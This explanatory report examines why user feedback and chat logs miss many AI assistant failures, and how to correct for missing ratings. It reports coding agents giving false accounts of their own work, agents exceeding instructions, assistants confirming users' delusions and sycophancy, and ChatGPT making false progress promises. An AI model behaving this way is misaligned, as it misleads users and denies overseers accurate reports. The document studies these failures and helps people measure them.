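*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether people notice a chatbot's errors. Each of the 180 participants used a chatbot for three everyday decisions, and two of the three answers broke a requirement listed on the same screen. For example, a smart lock had to be installed within a week, but the answer gave a delivery time of two weeks. Afterward, the researchers explained each error and asked participants whether they had noticed it. Participants said they had in 50% of cases when the chatbot answered directly and in 40% when it first asked about their preferences. The difference was not statistically significant.

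Both figures are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use. The researchers had told participants to compare the answers with the requirements, and some people may have claimed, after hearing about an error, that they had already noticed it.

The type of error also affects whether users notice it. In a pilot study, 21 people each saw one answer that broke a stated requirement and another that contradicted its source. Six people identified the broken requirement, but only one identified the contradiction.

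A feature that users like can make them less careful. When the chatbot asked questions first, participants were more satisfied but spent less time reviewing its answers (an average of 55 seconds, compared with 81). They accepted 52% of the faulty answers unchanged, up from 39% without the questions. They were also less likely to point out an error on a topic the chatbot had asked about than on other topics. A developer who added such questions might receive fewer complaints partly because users were checking less.

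*The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that when a chatbot was wrong, people who trusted it more were less likely to find the right answer, while people who knew more about chatbots were more likely to.

Many people judge an answer by how plausible it seems. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (Shoufan and Esmaeil, 2026) asked 63 computer engineering students how they identify false information from AI. Just over half of the useful comments described judging the answer by impression, most often because it seemed illogical, inconsistent or unexpected. A plausible error would not stand out in this way. The other comments described some kind of check, such as consulting course notes or asking the model again.

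### Blaming the assistant

A user who notices a wrong result may suspect the data, another program or their own instructions instead of the assistant. In the monthly revenue example, the team fixed the checkout and never looked at the assistant's function.

*IntelliExplain*, a 2024 study of people who were not professional programmers, found that some participants blamed errors in a chatbot's code on their own unclear questions. Only about 40% of the feedback participants gave on the code was accurate, so users may misdescribe the fault even when they suspect the assistant.

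Experience with AI may make users more likely to blame themselves when it fails. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), participants judged scenarios in which an AI behaved badly toward a person. They often blamed the person, and the more experienced users frequently cited poor prompting. If people judge their own conversations the same way, experience could make them better at noticing failures but less inclined to blame the assistant.

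Users are less likely to blame themselves when the assistant's conduct is the problem. An incorrect program has many more possible causes than a manipulative message. In a scenario about simulated authority in *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), 22 participants blamed the company for the chatbot's manipulative behavior, eight blamed the model and two blamed the user.

### Submitting a report

Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied how 372 Google developers used an internal coding assistant over nine weeks. The developers clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 0.6% of roughly 36,000 turns, and 2% of conversations had at least one rated turn.

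These percentages suggest that P(submitted) is low, although they don't measure it directly, because they include praise and most turns may have contained no failure. Suppose the developers had noticed a failure and blamed the assistant in 10% of turns. Even if every rating had been a complaint about one of those failures, the developers would have reported only 6% of them. Complaints typed into the chat are probably more common, since software classified about 7% of turns as negative in tone.

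Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, interviewed 16 people about why they don't give feedback. Some restart the conversation, switch to another assistant or fix the answer themselves because it is faster. Others find it hard to explain what is wrong, and several inexperienced users did not know they could give feedback. The researchers also cite a collection of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations in which fewer than 4% contained feedback. Some of that feedback was as vague as "wrong", from which a developer can learn little about what failed.

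Asking people directly helps, but they still don't report every failure they notice. Zheng and colleagues asked participants after each answer whether they wanted anything changed, and those who did had to write a request. In these requests, participants named only 72% of the errors they later said they had noticed.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. It covers 100,000 conversations, and no conversation contains more than one failure.

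| Failure | Cases | P(noticed) | P(blamed) | P(submitted) | Capture rate | Expected reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashing code | 500 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 4.05% | 20.25 |
| Subtly wrong code | 2,000 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.125% | 2.5 |
| Invented citations | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.45% | 4.5 |
| Total | 3,500 | – | – | – | 0.78% | 27.25 |

Subtly wrong code accounts for 57% of the failures but only 9% of the reports, while crashes account for 14% of the failures and 74% of the reports. A developer who ranked the problems by number of reports would get their order of frequency exactly backward, even though users are equally willing to report any failure they notice and blame on the assistant.

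The same doubt applies to real rankings. Shoufan and Esmaeil cite an analysis of three million mobile app reviews in which hallucinations made up 1.75% of the reports of AI errors. That share may be low because hallucinations were a small part of the errors, or because reviewers missed most of them.

Trends in user reports can also be misleading. Suppose a new model turns 400 of the 500 crashes into subtle errors, perhaps by writing code that catches an error and substitutes a default value. The number of failures stays at 3,500, but expected reports fall by about 58%.

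| Failure | Cases, old model | Cases, new model | Reports, old model | Reports, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashing code | 500 | 100 | 20.25 | 4.05 |
| Subtly wrong code | 2,000 | 2,400 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Invented citations | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Total | 3,500 | 3,500 | 27.25 | 11.55 |

If the new model had eliminated those 400 crashes without adding any subtle errors, users would have filed 11.05 reports. The difference between fixing the crashes and hiding them is half a report per 100,000 conversations, which a developer could easily mistake for ordinary variation.

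The mix of reports also changes. Invented citations rise from 17% to 39% of reports, even though the model invents no more of them than before. A developer who watched only the percentages might think the model was inventing more citations.

Reports can also rise because a product has improved. If the assistant began previewing each cited source, and users noticed 40% of invented citations instead of 10%, reports of them would rise from 4.5 to 18 even though users would be better protected.

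A developer who fixes the most-reported problem first would start with crashes. Eliminating 80% of crashes would remove 59% of reports but only 11% of failures, while eliminating 80% of the subtle errors would remove 7% of reports and 46% of failures. Crashes might still deserve priority if they were easy to fix or did more harm, but the developer can't tell that from the number of reports. A team judged by complaint volume would have little reason to work on the subtle errors.

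### Outputs whose quality users cannot judge

Economists classify goods by when buyers can judge their quality. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished between qualities that buyers can determine by inspecting a good before they buy it and qualities that they cannot. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of a search good, which buyers can inspect first, and wine as an example of an experience good, which they have to try.

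Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introduced the term credence goods for a further category, goods whose quality buyers may be unable to judge even after use. Repairs are a common example. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) point out in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* that customers may still worry, after paying the bill, that the expert charged for work that was unnecessary or never done.

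With an assistant, the decision to rely on an answer takes the place of the purchase.

| Type of good | When the user can judge it | Examples of assistant output |
|---|---|---|
| Search good | On reading it | The tone of a letter, the length of a summary |
| Experience good | After using it | A recipe, a program that may crash |
| Credence good | Perhaps never | The security of a program, a legal argument written for a layperson |

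The same output can belong to different categories for different people. A lawyer can judge a legal argument that a client has to take on trust. A citation is a search good for someone who looks it up but works like a credence good for someone who doesn't. A program may be an experience good on everyday inputs and a credence good on rare ones. Users will mostly report faults they can see when they read the output or soon after they use it.

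The comparison with repairs has a limit. A mechanic usually knows whether a part needed replacing, so the customer's problem is getting the mechanic to be honest. The company behind an assistant has usually not examined the individual answer and may not know whether it is correct. Even if the company were honest, someone would first have to check the work.

### Failures that users rate favorably

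Users respond to some failures with praise instead of complaints. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere looked for conversations with Claude that might lead people to believe false things, or to judge or act in ways that did not reflect their own values. They call this disempowerment "potential" because a transcript rarely shows what the person went on to believe or do.

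Claude models screened and classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort someone's view of reality, such as by confirming a delusion or supplying fabricated information. In some of the worst cases, Claude repeatedly agreed that a user was the target of a conspiracy and cited ordinary coincidences as proof.

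The researchers classified a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did conversations in which users appeared to have actually adopted a false belief. But ratings were well below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values. Some of these users had sent a message that Claude drafted, then returned to say that it did not sound like them and that they regretted sending it.

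This contrast suggests that ratings fall when people recognize the harm. But the method partly produces the contrast, because the researchers used expressions of regret to identify harmful actions, and people who express regret are likely to give a poor rating. The ratings also applied to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. So the study does not establish that users prefer to be misled.

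Failures that earn praise distort ratings more than failures that go unreported. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rated conversations endorse a false belief, and 90% of those get a thumbs-up, compared with 80% of the rest. Overall approval is 80.5%. If the assistant corrected the false beliefs and only 60% of those 50 users approved, overall approval would fall to 79% even though the assistant had improved. OpenAI's GPT-4o update showed that training on such ratings can make a model sycophantic.

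Sharma, McCain and colleagues also found that conversations with disempowerment potential became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025. They could not determine why, but one possibility they raise is that better models made fewer basic errors, so other problems made up more of the feedback. In the worked example, the share of invented citations rises for the same reason.

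Users may also fail to distinguish good help from bad. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, had 24 machine-learning novices fix faulty models using two chatbots, one that affirmed their misconceptions and one that corrected them. The novices did significantly worse with the agreeable chatbot, but rated the two as equally helpful and reliable. In interviews, 71% said they had noticed no difference. Most users of a commercial assistant never get to try two versions, as these participants did.

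### What a very large number of users can reveal

Popular assistants have so many users that even a tiny capture rate can produce some reports. At the rates in the worked example, ten million conversations would produce about 250 reports of subtly wrong code. A developer who read them carefully would learn that the problem exists and could start looking for more cases.

User reports can be valuable even when there are few of them. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took 1,000 real cases in which a user had given negative feedback and asked two models to revise the answers with and without it. The larger model resolved the user's complaint in 89% of cases with the feedback and 70% without it. In cases where only the larger model's revision with feedback resolved the complaint, an LLM judge comparing its two revisions preferred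 that one just 34% of the time. These figures are approximate, because another LLM judge decided which complaints had been resolved and its verdicts agreed only weakly with a human check. Still, they suggest that users point out some problems that automated review would miss.

Even a large number of reports is not enough to estimate how common a failure is unless the capture rate is known. With a capture rate of 0.125%, 250 reports represent 200,000 failures, or 2% of the ten million conversations. If users noticed only 1% of these failures instead of 5%, the same 250 reports would represent a million failures, or 10% of conversations. Random variation in the number of reports would shift either estimate by only about 13%. More conversations would reduce that error, but not the uncertainty about the capture rate.

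User reports can't even show that a failure exists unless a user notices it. If users noticed one in a million cases of subtly wrong code, and the other factors stayed the same, the expected number of reports from ten million conversations would be 0.005. The expected number for calculator hacking, which OpenAI's graders found in the logs, may have been nearly as low.

Adding users helps only if some of them have evidence that the others lack. A skilled user might inspect the model's tool calls, or an accountant might compare a report with bank records. If the product doesn't show anyone what went wrong and the error has no visible consequences, ten million users are no more likely to report it than one.

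## Failures in conversation logs that drew no complaint

Developers and researchers can search saved conversations for failures that users never reported. Some look for failures directly, so a person or an LLM judge has to decide what counts as one. Others look for objections or signs of frustration, but this method still depends on the user reacting in the chat.

### Visible and invisible failures in WildChat

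Potts and Sudhof randomly sampled 100,000 English WildChat conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024, after removing immediate refusals and attempts to get around the model's rules. Their judge, Claude Opus 4.6, found a failure in 62,557 of the conversations.

| Label | What the judge looked for | Conversations | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | The user corrected the assistant, repeated the request or showed frustration | 7,632 | 12% |
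| Invisible | Something went wrong and the user did not react | 49,368 | 79% |
| Mixed | The user reacted to some problems but not to others | 5,557 | 9% |

Opus assigned these labels from the tags that three models had given each conversation, without reading the conversation. Of the 63 possible tags, 50 describe the assistant's behavior, such as a factual error or a missed intention, and 13 describe the user's, such as a correction. Opus also sorted the invisible and mixed failures into eight patterns.

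Three patterns were each more common than all the visible failures combined. The most common was the walkaway, in which the conversation stops with the user's problem unsolved. The next most common were the silent mismatch, a plausible answer to a question the user did not ask, and the confidence trap, a wrong answer that the user accepts. The confidence trap often occurred with a rarer pattern in which the assistant contradicts its earlier statements without admitting the change. Only ten conversations fitted none of the seven specific patterns.

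Silent mismatches were most closely associated with creative writing, and visible failures with software development, where users can run the code and are often experts. Potts and Sudhof suggest worrying more about subjects with few visible failures, because users there may not be catching the mistakes.

### What the 79% includes

In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message, so the log cannot contain a complaint about the answer. Among conversations with more than one user message, the share of failures that are invisible falls to 50%.

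Potts and Sudhof's totals imply that most invisible failures came from single-message conversations, although they say otherwise. There were 13,189 visible and mixed failures. If half the failures in longer conversations were invisible, those conversations contained at most 13,189 invisible failures. The rest, at least 36,179 or 73% of all invisible failures, must have come from single-message conversations. The 50% rate in longer conversations is therefore the better guide to how often users who kept writing to the assistant let a failure pass.

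An abrupt ending is also weak evidence of failure, because a satisfied user who copies a recipe and closes the window leaves the same record as one who gives up. The judge's instructions for the walkaway nevertheless include the line "the absence of a signal IS the signal". Two judges agreed on whether this pattern was present only 49% of the time when they read the conversations directly, but 91% of the time when they both worked from the tags, although the tags contained no new information about what the user thought.

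The tags were uncertain too. Agreement between the models, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.49 on whether an answer contained a factual error and 0.46 on whether it was falsely confident. All these figures compare models with one another, so they do not show how often the labels were right.

Wrong labels would change the failure rate more than the share of failures that are invisible. If a quarter of the invisible failures were really successes, the share of conversations with a failure would drop from 63% to 50%, but the invisible share of failures would drop only from 79% to 74%. Errors that all three models missed would raise both figures.

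### The same prompts with newer models

To see whether the results still applied, Potts and Sudhof gave the prompts from 2,000 single-message conversations to four newer models. These were OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original answers to under 10% for the newer models, and the judge labeled the great majority of the remaining failures invisible.

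That last result was almost inevitable, because the people who wrote the prompts never saw the new answers and so could not object to them. The rerun is evidence that newer models fail less often on old prompts, but it cannot show whether users would notice the remaining failures.

The size of the improvement is also uncertain. The totals for the main sample imply that at least 57% of single-message conversations contained a failure, which is hard to reconcile with a starting rate of 41.7%. Opus 4.6 also judged its own answers, and it may overlook the same mistakes it makes when answering. The rerun also leaves out the longer and harder jobs that people give assistants now compared with 2023.

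Some habits became more common. The taggers marked 27.9% of Sonnet's answers as giving more than the user asked for, compared with 17.2% of the original answers, but they often disagreed about this tag.

### Pushback in 20,574 coding sessions

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked only for failures that developers had objected to. They collected 20,574 coding-agent sessions. Of these, 14,789 came from public files that developers had exported with SpecStory, a tool for saving coding chats, and 5,785 came from SWE-chat.

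GPT-5.4 read each session and listed episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or pushed back. In a second pass, it removed episodes that the conversation did not support, leaving 16,118 of 29,896. Two reviewers checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% of them genuine.

In one episode, a developer asked an agent to confirm that every part of a task was complete and working. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place. The developer then tried the feature and got an error because the database lacked a required column.

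| Problem | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or the problem | 11.6% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.2% |
| Ran a faulty command | 2.9% |

(An episode can have more than one problem, so the shares add up to more than 100%.)

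These shares depend partly on what developers mention. Tang and colleagues point out that developers tend to complain when an instruction is ignored, but may fix a small coding error in the editor without mentioning it. Faulty code is therefore probably more common, relative to broken instructions, than the table shows.

In about 39% of the records that the second pass rejected, or roughly 5,300, GPT-5.4 classified the behavior as wrong but no developer had visibly objected. Many of these cases were probably harmless, but the pass also removed any real failures among them because the developer hadn't complained.

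The same selection affects the study's findings about repairs. Only 9.3% of the episodes had a visible resolution. In 91% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back, and in 3% it corrected itself. Agents may correct themselves more often than this, because an agent that caught its own mistake before the developer mentioned it would usually not have produced an episode.

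### Fewer failures or fewer objections

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell. Broken instructions and inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of episodes, while the share involving faulty code and wrong diagnoses shrank.

As with user reports, fewer episodes could mean that agents failed less often or that developers objected to a smaller share of the failures.

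Better models are probably part of the explanation, since coding agents improved a great deal over this period and the share of faulty code shrank. Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards correct code and finished tasks, but that obedience to a developer's instructions and honest reporting are harder to measure and reward. That would explain why inaccurate self-reporting became a larger share of the remaining failures.

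But developers have also been handing more of the work to agents. In SWE-chat, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code (code saved to the project's history) rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. A developer who writes none of the code may read less of it and object to fewer faults. These figures overlap with only the last few months of Tang and colleagues' data, so they cannot show how much this shift affected the result.

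The rate could also have fallen because command-line sessions became more common in the later months. Developers objected about 13 times per 100 messages when the agent worked inside a code editor, but about five times per 100 when they ran it from the command line. If command-line sessions had grown from 10% to 50% of all messages, the overall rate would have fallen by about 26% without any change in either setting. Tang and colleagues report how the mix of problems changed within each setting, but not how the rate of objections changed.

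The shift toward command-line work also weakens the finding that the share of inaccurate self-reports rose. They made up 27% of episodes on the command line and 20% in editors, so the shift alone would raise their overall share. Their share also rose within each setting, but not by a statistically significant amount. The increase in the share of broken instructions was statistically significant in both settings.

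The growing share of false reports doesn't mean that they became more frequent, because the overall rate of episodes was falling. Agents probably wrote faulty code less often by the end of the period, but we cannot tell from these data how much less often, or whether developers missed more of the faulty code that remained.

### Pushback and missing sessions in SWE-chat

The SWE-chat sessions come from developers who installed Entire, an open-source tool that records conversations with coding agents and links them to the resulting code. The first release of *SWE-chat*, in April 2026, had about 6,000 sessions and 63,000 user prompts. By September the collection had grown to almost 18,000 sessions and 229,000 prompts from more than 700 projects. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own project.

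In the Claude Code sessions, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%. Together, these make up about half of all turns, roughly ten times the rate at which Tang and colleagues found episodes in command-line sessions.

The definitions explain much of this difference. *SWE-chat* counts every message that corrects, rejects or reports a problem with the agent's work, while Tang and colleagues combine messages about the same breakdown into one episode. *SWE-chat*'s "correction" category also includes users' changes of mind, such as "on second thought, skip the tests". The model that sorted the messages agreed with humans on whether a message was pushback in only 79 of 100 test cases. So the agents did not necessarily fail on half of their turns.

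Pushback stayed fairly stable from January to September, although vibe coding more than doubled. Pushback was also about equally common whether the agent wrote all, some or none of the committed code. This suggests that developers who leave the coding to an agent still object when they see something they dislike.

The researchers ran an automatic security scanner on the code before and after each commit and counted new warnings. Vibe-coded changes introduced 0.47 potential vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 in code that the developer and agent wrote together. Users pushed back about as often in both cases, which would make sense if most of these flaws had no visible symptoms. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed and one rule about automation settings produced a third of the warnings.

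The logs also miss some failures that users noticed. Entire saves a session along with the code it produces, so if a developer discards all the code, the session may never enter the collection. An LLM judge gave the recorded sessions an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. If abandoned sessions made up 20% of the total and each scored zero, the average across all sessions would be 58.6.

### Challenged reports and audited reports

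SWE-chat allows a rough comparison between the false reports that developers challenged and those that researchers found by checking. Yang and colleagues began their study of challenged claims with 1,221 records that Tang and colleagues had labeled as inaccurate self-reporting. Tang and colleagues' study included 5,785 sessions from SWE-chat. At most 21% of those sessions contained one of the records, and the share would be that high only if every record came from a different SWE-chat session.

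In their separate audit, Yang and colleagues drew 500 sessions, some of which had no suitable report. They found an unfaithful claim in 37% of the 435 reports they obtained. Using all 500 sessions as the denominator makes the two figures easier to compare.

| | Challenged by developers | Found by audit |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions searched | 5,785 | 500 |
| Material checked | The whole session | One report per session |
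| What counts | A developer objected, and a model labeled the problem as inaccurate self-reporting | A researcher found at least one false or unsupported claim |
| Sessions affected | At most 1,221 | At least 162 |
| Share of sessions | At most 21% | At least 32% |

If the 500 sessions were typical, at least a third of the sessions with an unfaithful report drew no recorded challenge. The real proportion is probably higher, because a single session may account for several of the 1,221 records and the audit checked only one report per session. Yang and colleagues also went back to the transcripts and applied a stricter test, which required that the agent had admitted or corrected the claim after the user challenged it. Only 297 cases met it, equal to about 5% of the 5,785 sessions.

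The two figures do not cover the same sessions, however. Yang and colleagues drew the 500 separately and excluded sessions they had used to develop their methods. They also do not explicitly state that all 1,221 records come from SWE-chat, although their study is about SWE-chat. If some came from the SpecStory files, the 21% would be lower. Chance variation in the sample of 500 could move the 32% by about four points either way, which is not enough to close the gap.

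The difference between auditors' and developers' standards is a more serious problem. Auditors count small slips, and they count a claim that goes beyond the evidence even if it later turns out to be true. A developer has little reason to challenge such a claim. More than a third of the 162 reports may have contained nothing worth challenging, in which case the gap would disappear. Yang and colleagues say their figure describes the sampled reports and is not an estimate for the whole collection.

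The comparison also does not show how many false reports fooled developers. Some developers may have noticed a false claim and fixed the work themselves, and the search for pushback probably missed some real challenges. The comparison suggests that many unfaithful reports draw no objection in the chat, but it does not provide a reliable estimate of the share that objections capture.

### Looking for conversations in which the user's mood worsens

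After a failure, users may give shorter replies or become more anxious or discouraged without saying that the assistant did anything wrong. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI searches for such changes in ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allow it.

1. An LLM judge looks for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse.
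2. The judge considers whether something ChatGPT did could have caused the change, and quotes the evidence.
3. Models group the problems they find into common themes.

The judge can look for failures without being given a list of them. OpenAI found that conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of its Model Spec, the company's published rules for model behavior.

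In one case, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work on a task in the background and gave delivery times, although it could not work in the background. The user waited for hours and grew more frustrated. ChatGPT then contradicted its earlier progress reports and admitted that it could not do the task. The judge could identify the false promises by comparing ChatGPT's messages with one another.

In another case, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data. The request was ambiguous, and ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows without asking first or making a backup. The user ran it and replied, annoyed, that all the data was gone. Sheahan notes that the mistake would have been hard to detect without that reply.

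The method can also find problems that the user has not identified. A person asking for advice about a difficult situation may become steadily more upset as the conversation continues, but blame the situation or be unable to say what is wrong with the advice. The judge can read the whole exchange and assess whether the advice made things worse. Sheahan reports that the judges sometimes found violations that users did not seem to perceive at all.

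The search caught some of these failures by luck. In one conversation, ChatGPT polished a user's message pleading with another person for a gift card, a request that looked like a possible romance scam. The search picked up the conversation because the message described the user as distressed, which the judge classified as a worsening mood, so it might have missed a calmer message.

Searching only these conversations could still miss most violations. Sheahan does not report how many conversations show a worsening mood or contain a violation. Suppose the mood worsens in 5% of conversations, and these are twice as likely as the rest to contain a violation. They would then contain only about 10% of all violations, whatever the overall rate. OpenAI would find more violations per conversation examined, but it would miss the other 90%.

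The method may also account for part of the doubled rate. A judge that can see the user's reaction may be more likely to fault an answer when the user is upset than to fault the same answer when the user seems content. Users also get upset when the assistant behaves well, for example by refusing to help with something harmful or giving accurate bad news.

OpenAI checked the judges' findings against what it already knew about the models. The judges found that GPT-5 had a less casual tone than GPT-4o and made fewer untrue statements, and that GPT-5.1 followed instructions better than GPT-5. These findings matched social media feedback and the company's release notes. The agreement shows that the judges can detect real differences between models, but people already knew about these differences, so it is a weaker test of whether the method finds failures nobody has noticed.

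This method cannot find failures that leave the user content. The employee who received the monthly revenue function saw the correct total and had no reason to be annoyed. The shop discovered the missing orders two months later, outside the chat. A user who accepts an invented citation without opening it may thank the assistant. A user may even end the conversation in a better mood because the assistant confirmed their false belief.

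## Correcting feedback for who gives it

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down records the user's opinion, so nobody has to infer it from the conversation. But few users click, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Each statistical method for correcting such differences depends on an assumption about why the other ratings are missing.

### Ratings that are missing not at random

Ratings are missing at random if a user's chance of leaving one does not depend on what the rating would be. The developer can then average the ratings, because the rated answers resemble the rest. If the chance does depend on the rating, for example because annoyed users click more often than satisfied ones, the ratings are missing not at random. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that the assumption of missingness at random is rarely credible for data that researchers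 collect by passive observation.

Selection bias can make a system look worse or better than it is. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a commercial AI system whose ratings suggested a quality of 34%, compared with 83% after correction. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (Hong and Potteiger, 2026) reports the opposite pattern in 8,880 customer-support contacts at a consumer-goods company. Only 537 customers, about 6%, left a rating. GPT-4.1 read all the transcripts and estimated each customer's satisfaction on a five-point scale. The average was 3.62 for customers who left a rating and 2.91 for those who didn't. The researchers could check these estimates only for customers who had left ratings, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

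### What the ratings show without any assumption

Suppose an assistant gives 100,000 answers and users rate 2% of them, with 1,000 thumbs-up and 1,000 thumbs-down. The share of all answers that satisfied users could be anywhere from 1%, if every user who left one of the other 98,000 unrated was dissatisfied, to 99%, if they were all satisfied.

These limits are known as Manski's bounds, after the economist Charles Manski:

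share rated × share of ratings that are positive ≤ share satisfied ≤ share rated × share of ratings that are positive + share unrated

The gap between the limits always equals the share of answers without a rating, here 98 percentage points. The gap would be the same with ten million answers if users still rated only 2% of them. It would narrow to ten points only if users rated 90%.

A five-star scale does not reduce the uncertainty from missing ratings. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, show that the width of the range of possible averages is the length of the scale multiplied by the share of missing ratings. If 6% of customers respond, that range is 3.76 points wide, on a scale that spans four points from one to five.

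Three statisticians proposed a similar worst-case analysis for surveys in 1954, but one of them, William Cochran, later thought the bounds were too wide to be useful. Manski recommends starting with the bounds anyway, then adding assumptions to narrow them. Readers can then see how much of a precise answer comes from the data and how much from the assumptions.

### Inverse-probability weighting

One way to get a single estimate is to count each rating more heavily the less likely it was to be left. This is inverse-probability weighting:

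Estimated share satisfied = (1/N) × Σ 1/πᵢ

N is the total number of answers, πᵢ is the chance that answer i receives a rating, and the sum covers the answers with a thumbs-up. Suppose satisfied users rate 1.25% of their answers and dissatisfied users rate 5%. Each thumbs-up then represents 80 answers and each thumbs-down 20. The 1,000 thumbs-up represent 80,000 satisfied users, so the estimate is 80%, although only half the ratings were positive.

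The method requires the developer to know these chances, but the ratings do not reveal them. The developer sees who clicked but not how many satisfied users gave no rating. Each row below would produce the same 1,000 thumbs-up and 1,000 thumbs-down.

| Satisfied users who leave a rating | Dissatisfied users who leave a rating | Users who are satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25% | 5% | 80% |
| 2% | 2% | 50% |
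| 5% | 1.25% | 20% |

The relation behind the table is:

satisfied ÷ dissatisfied = (thumbs-up ÷ thumbs-down) × κ

Here κ is the probability that a dissatisfied user leaves a rating, divided by the probability that a satisfied user does. It is unrelated to Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement. More ratings make the ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down more precise, but they provide no information about κ.

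Comparisons over time are easier, because κ cancels out if it stays the same. If the positive share of ratings rises from 50% to 60% after an update, the number of satisfied users per dissatisfied user has risen by half, whatever the value of κ. But κ may change if the company redesigns the feedback button or if the new model's faults annoy people more than the old model's did.

### Reweighting by topic

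Developers usually don't know how satisfaction affects the chance of a rating, but they can see how that chance varies by topic. They can calculate the positive share of ratings within each topic, then average the topics according to how many answers each one contains:

Estimated share satisfied = Σ (n_c ÷ N) × (y_c ÷ m_c)

For topic c, n_c is the number of answers, m_c the number of ratings and y_c the number of positive ratings. Suppose the same 2,000 ratings divide as follows:

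| Topic | Answers | Ratings | Positive ratings | Positive share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 20,000 | 1,500 | 600 | 40% |
| Writing | 80,000 | 500 | 400 | 80% |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 50% |

Coding supplies 75% of the ratings but only 20% of the answers. Weighting each topic by its share of answers gives 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 80% = 72%. Inverse-probability weighting gives the same result if the developer sets each answer's chance of being rated to the fraction of answers in its topic that were rated.

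*Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (2026) describes applying a related method, raking, to user surveys. Raking adjusts the weights until the weighted respondents match the whole user population on several characteristics.

Reweighting by topic assumes that within each topic, satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to leave a rating. Morandi and Viswanathan give the example of password-reset questions, where frustrated users may well leave ratings more often than satisfied ones. If dissatisfied users were four times as likely to leave a rating in both topics of the example, the true share of satisfied users would be about 90% instead of 72%. If satisfied users were four times as likely, it would be about 43%.

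Developers can divide the topics more finely and see whether the estimate changes. A large change suggests that the original topics were too broad, but a stable estimate does not prove the assumption, because frustrated users may click more often in every topic, however narrow.

### Failures with no chance of a report

Weighting also requires every kind of case to have some chance of appearing in the data. If users never report a certain failure, its π is zero and the weight 1/π is undefined. No other weight would help, because there are no reports to multiply, so the estimate for that failure is zero whether it occurred five times or 50,000 times.

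A failure with a tiny chance of being reported is nearly as hard to count as one with no chance. Suppose users report a failure once in every 10,000 cases, and 5,000 answers contain it. There is a 61% chance that nobody reports it, which makes the estimate zero. Otherwise, each report counts as 10,000 failures, so the estimate is at least twice the true number. Even when the reporting rate is known, the method is right only on average over many repetitions, and a developer has only one set of reports.

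### A test with simulated ratings

Morandi and Viswanathan, at Cisco, tested whether rough knowledge of rating habits could make up for the missing information. Their model has three unknowns for each topic: the share of answers that are good, the chance that a user rates a good answer, and the chance that a user rates a bad one. The data contain only two numbers per topic, the rate at which users leave ratings and the share of those ratings that are positive, so many combinations of the unknowns fit equally well.

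They used UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 had scored AI answers to a large set of prompts:

1. They took 20,000 answers and called an answer good if GPT-4 had given it at least 7 out of 10. By this standard, 62.5% were good.
2. Software sorted the prompts into 18 topics. It could not place about half of them, and the researchers dropped those, leaving 10,232 answers.
3. They simulated users who rated between 2% and 12% of good answers, depending on the topic. The users were more likely to rate bad answers, by a factor that also varied by topic.
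4. They hid the GPT-4 scores and tried to recover the share of good answers from the simulated ratings.

Their most successful model started from two rough prior beliefs, that users rate about 7% of good answers and that they are about 2.5 times as likely to rate a bad one. Both allowed for considerable error, and neither directly specified how many answers were good. The table shows each estimate's error in percentage points.

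| Largest possible bias toward rating bad answers | Plain average of ratings | Reweighting by topic | Model with rough knowledge of rating habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 to 1 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 to 1 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 to 1 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

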